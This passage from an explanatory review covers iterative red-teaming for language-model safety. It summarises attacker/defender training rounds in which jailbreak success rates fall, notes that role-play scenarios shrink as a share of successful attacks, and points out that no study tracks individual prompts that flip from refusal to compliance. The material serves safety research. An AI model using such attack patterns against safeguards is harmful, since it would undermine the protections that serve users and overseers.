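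Other designs try to prevent forgetting without measuring it. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, ran two rounds of attack and defence. After each round they trained the original defender, rather than the latest version, on the successful attacks they had collected. The attacker's success rate eventually fell from 73% against the original defender to 7%. Role-playing and fictional scenarios made up about a quarter of the successful attacks in the first round and less than 5% in the second. These shares cover only the attacks that still worked, so they do not show what happened to any particular prompt. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a single model as both attacker and defender and replays past experience during training.

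None of these studies reports how many prompts a model refused after one round and complied with after a later one. Measuring this would require saving the refused prompts from each round and running each one several times on both versions of the model, because the same model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next.
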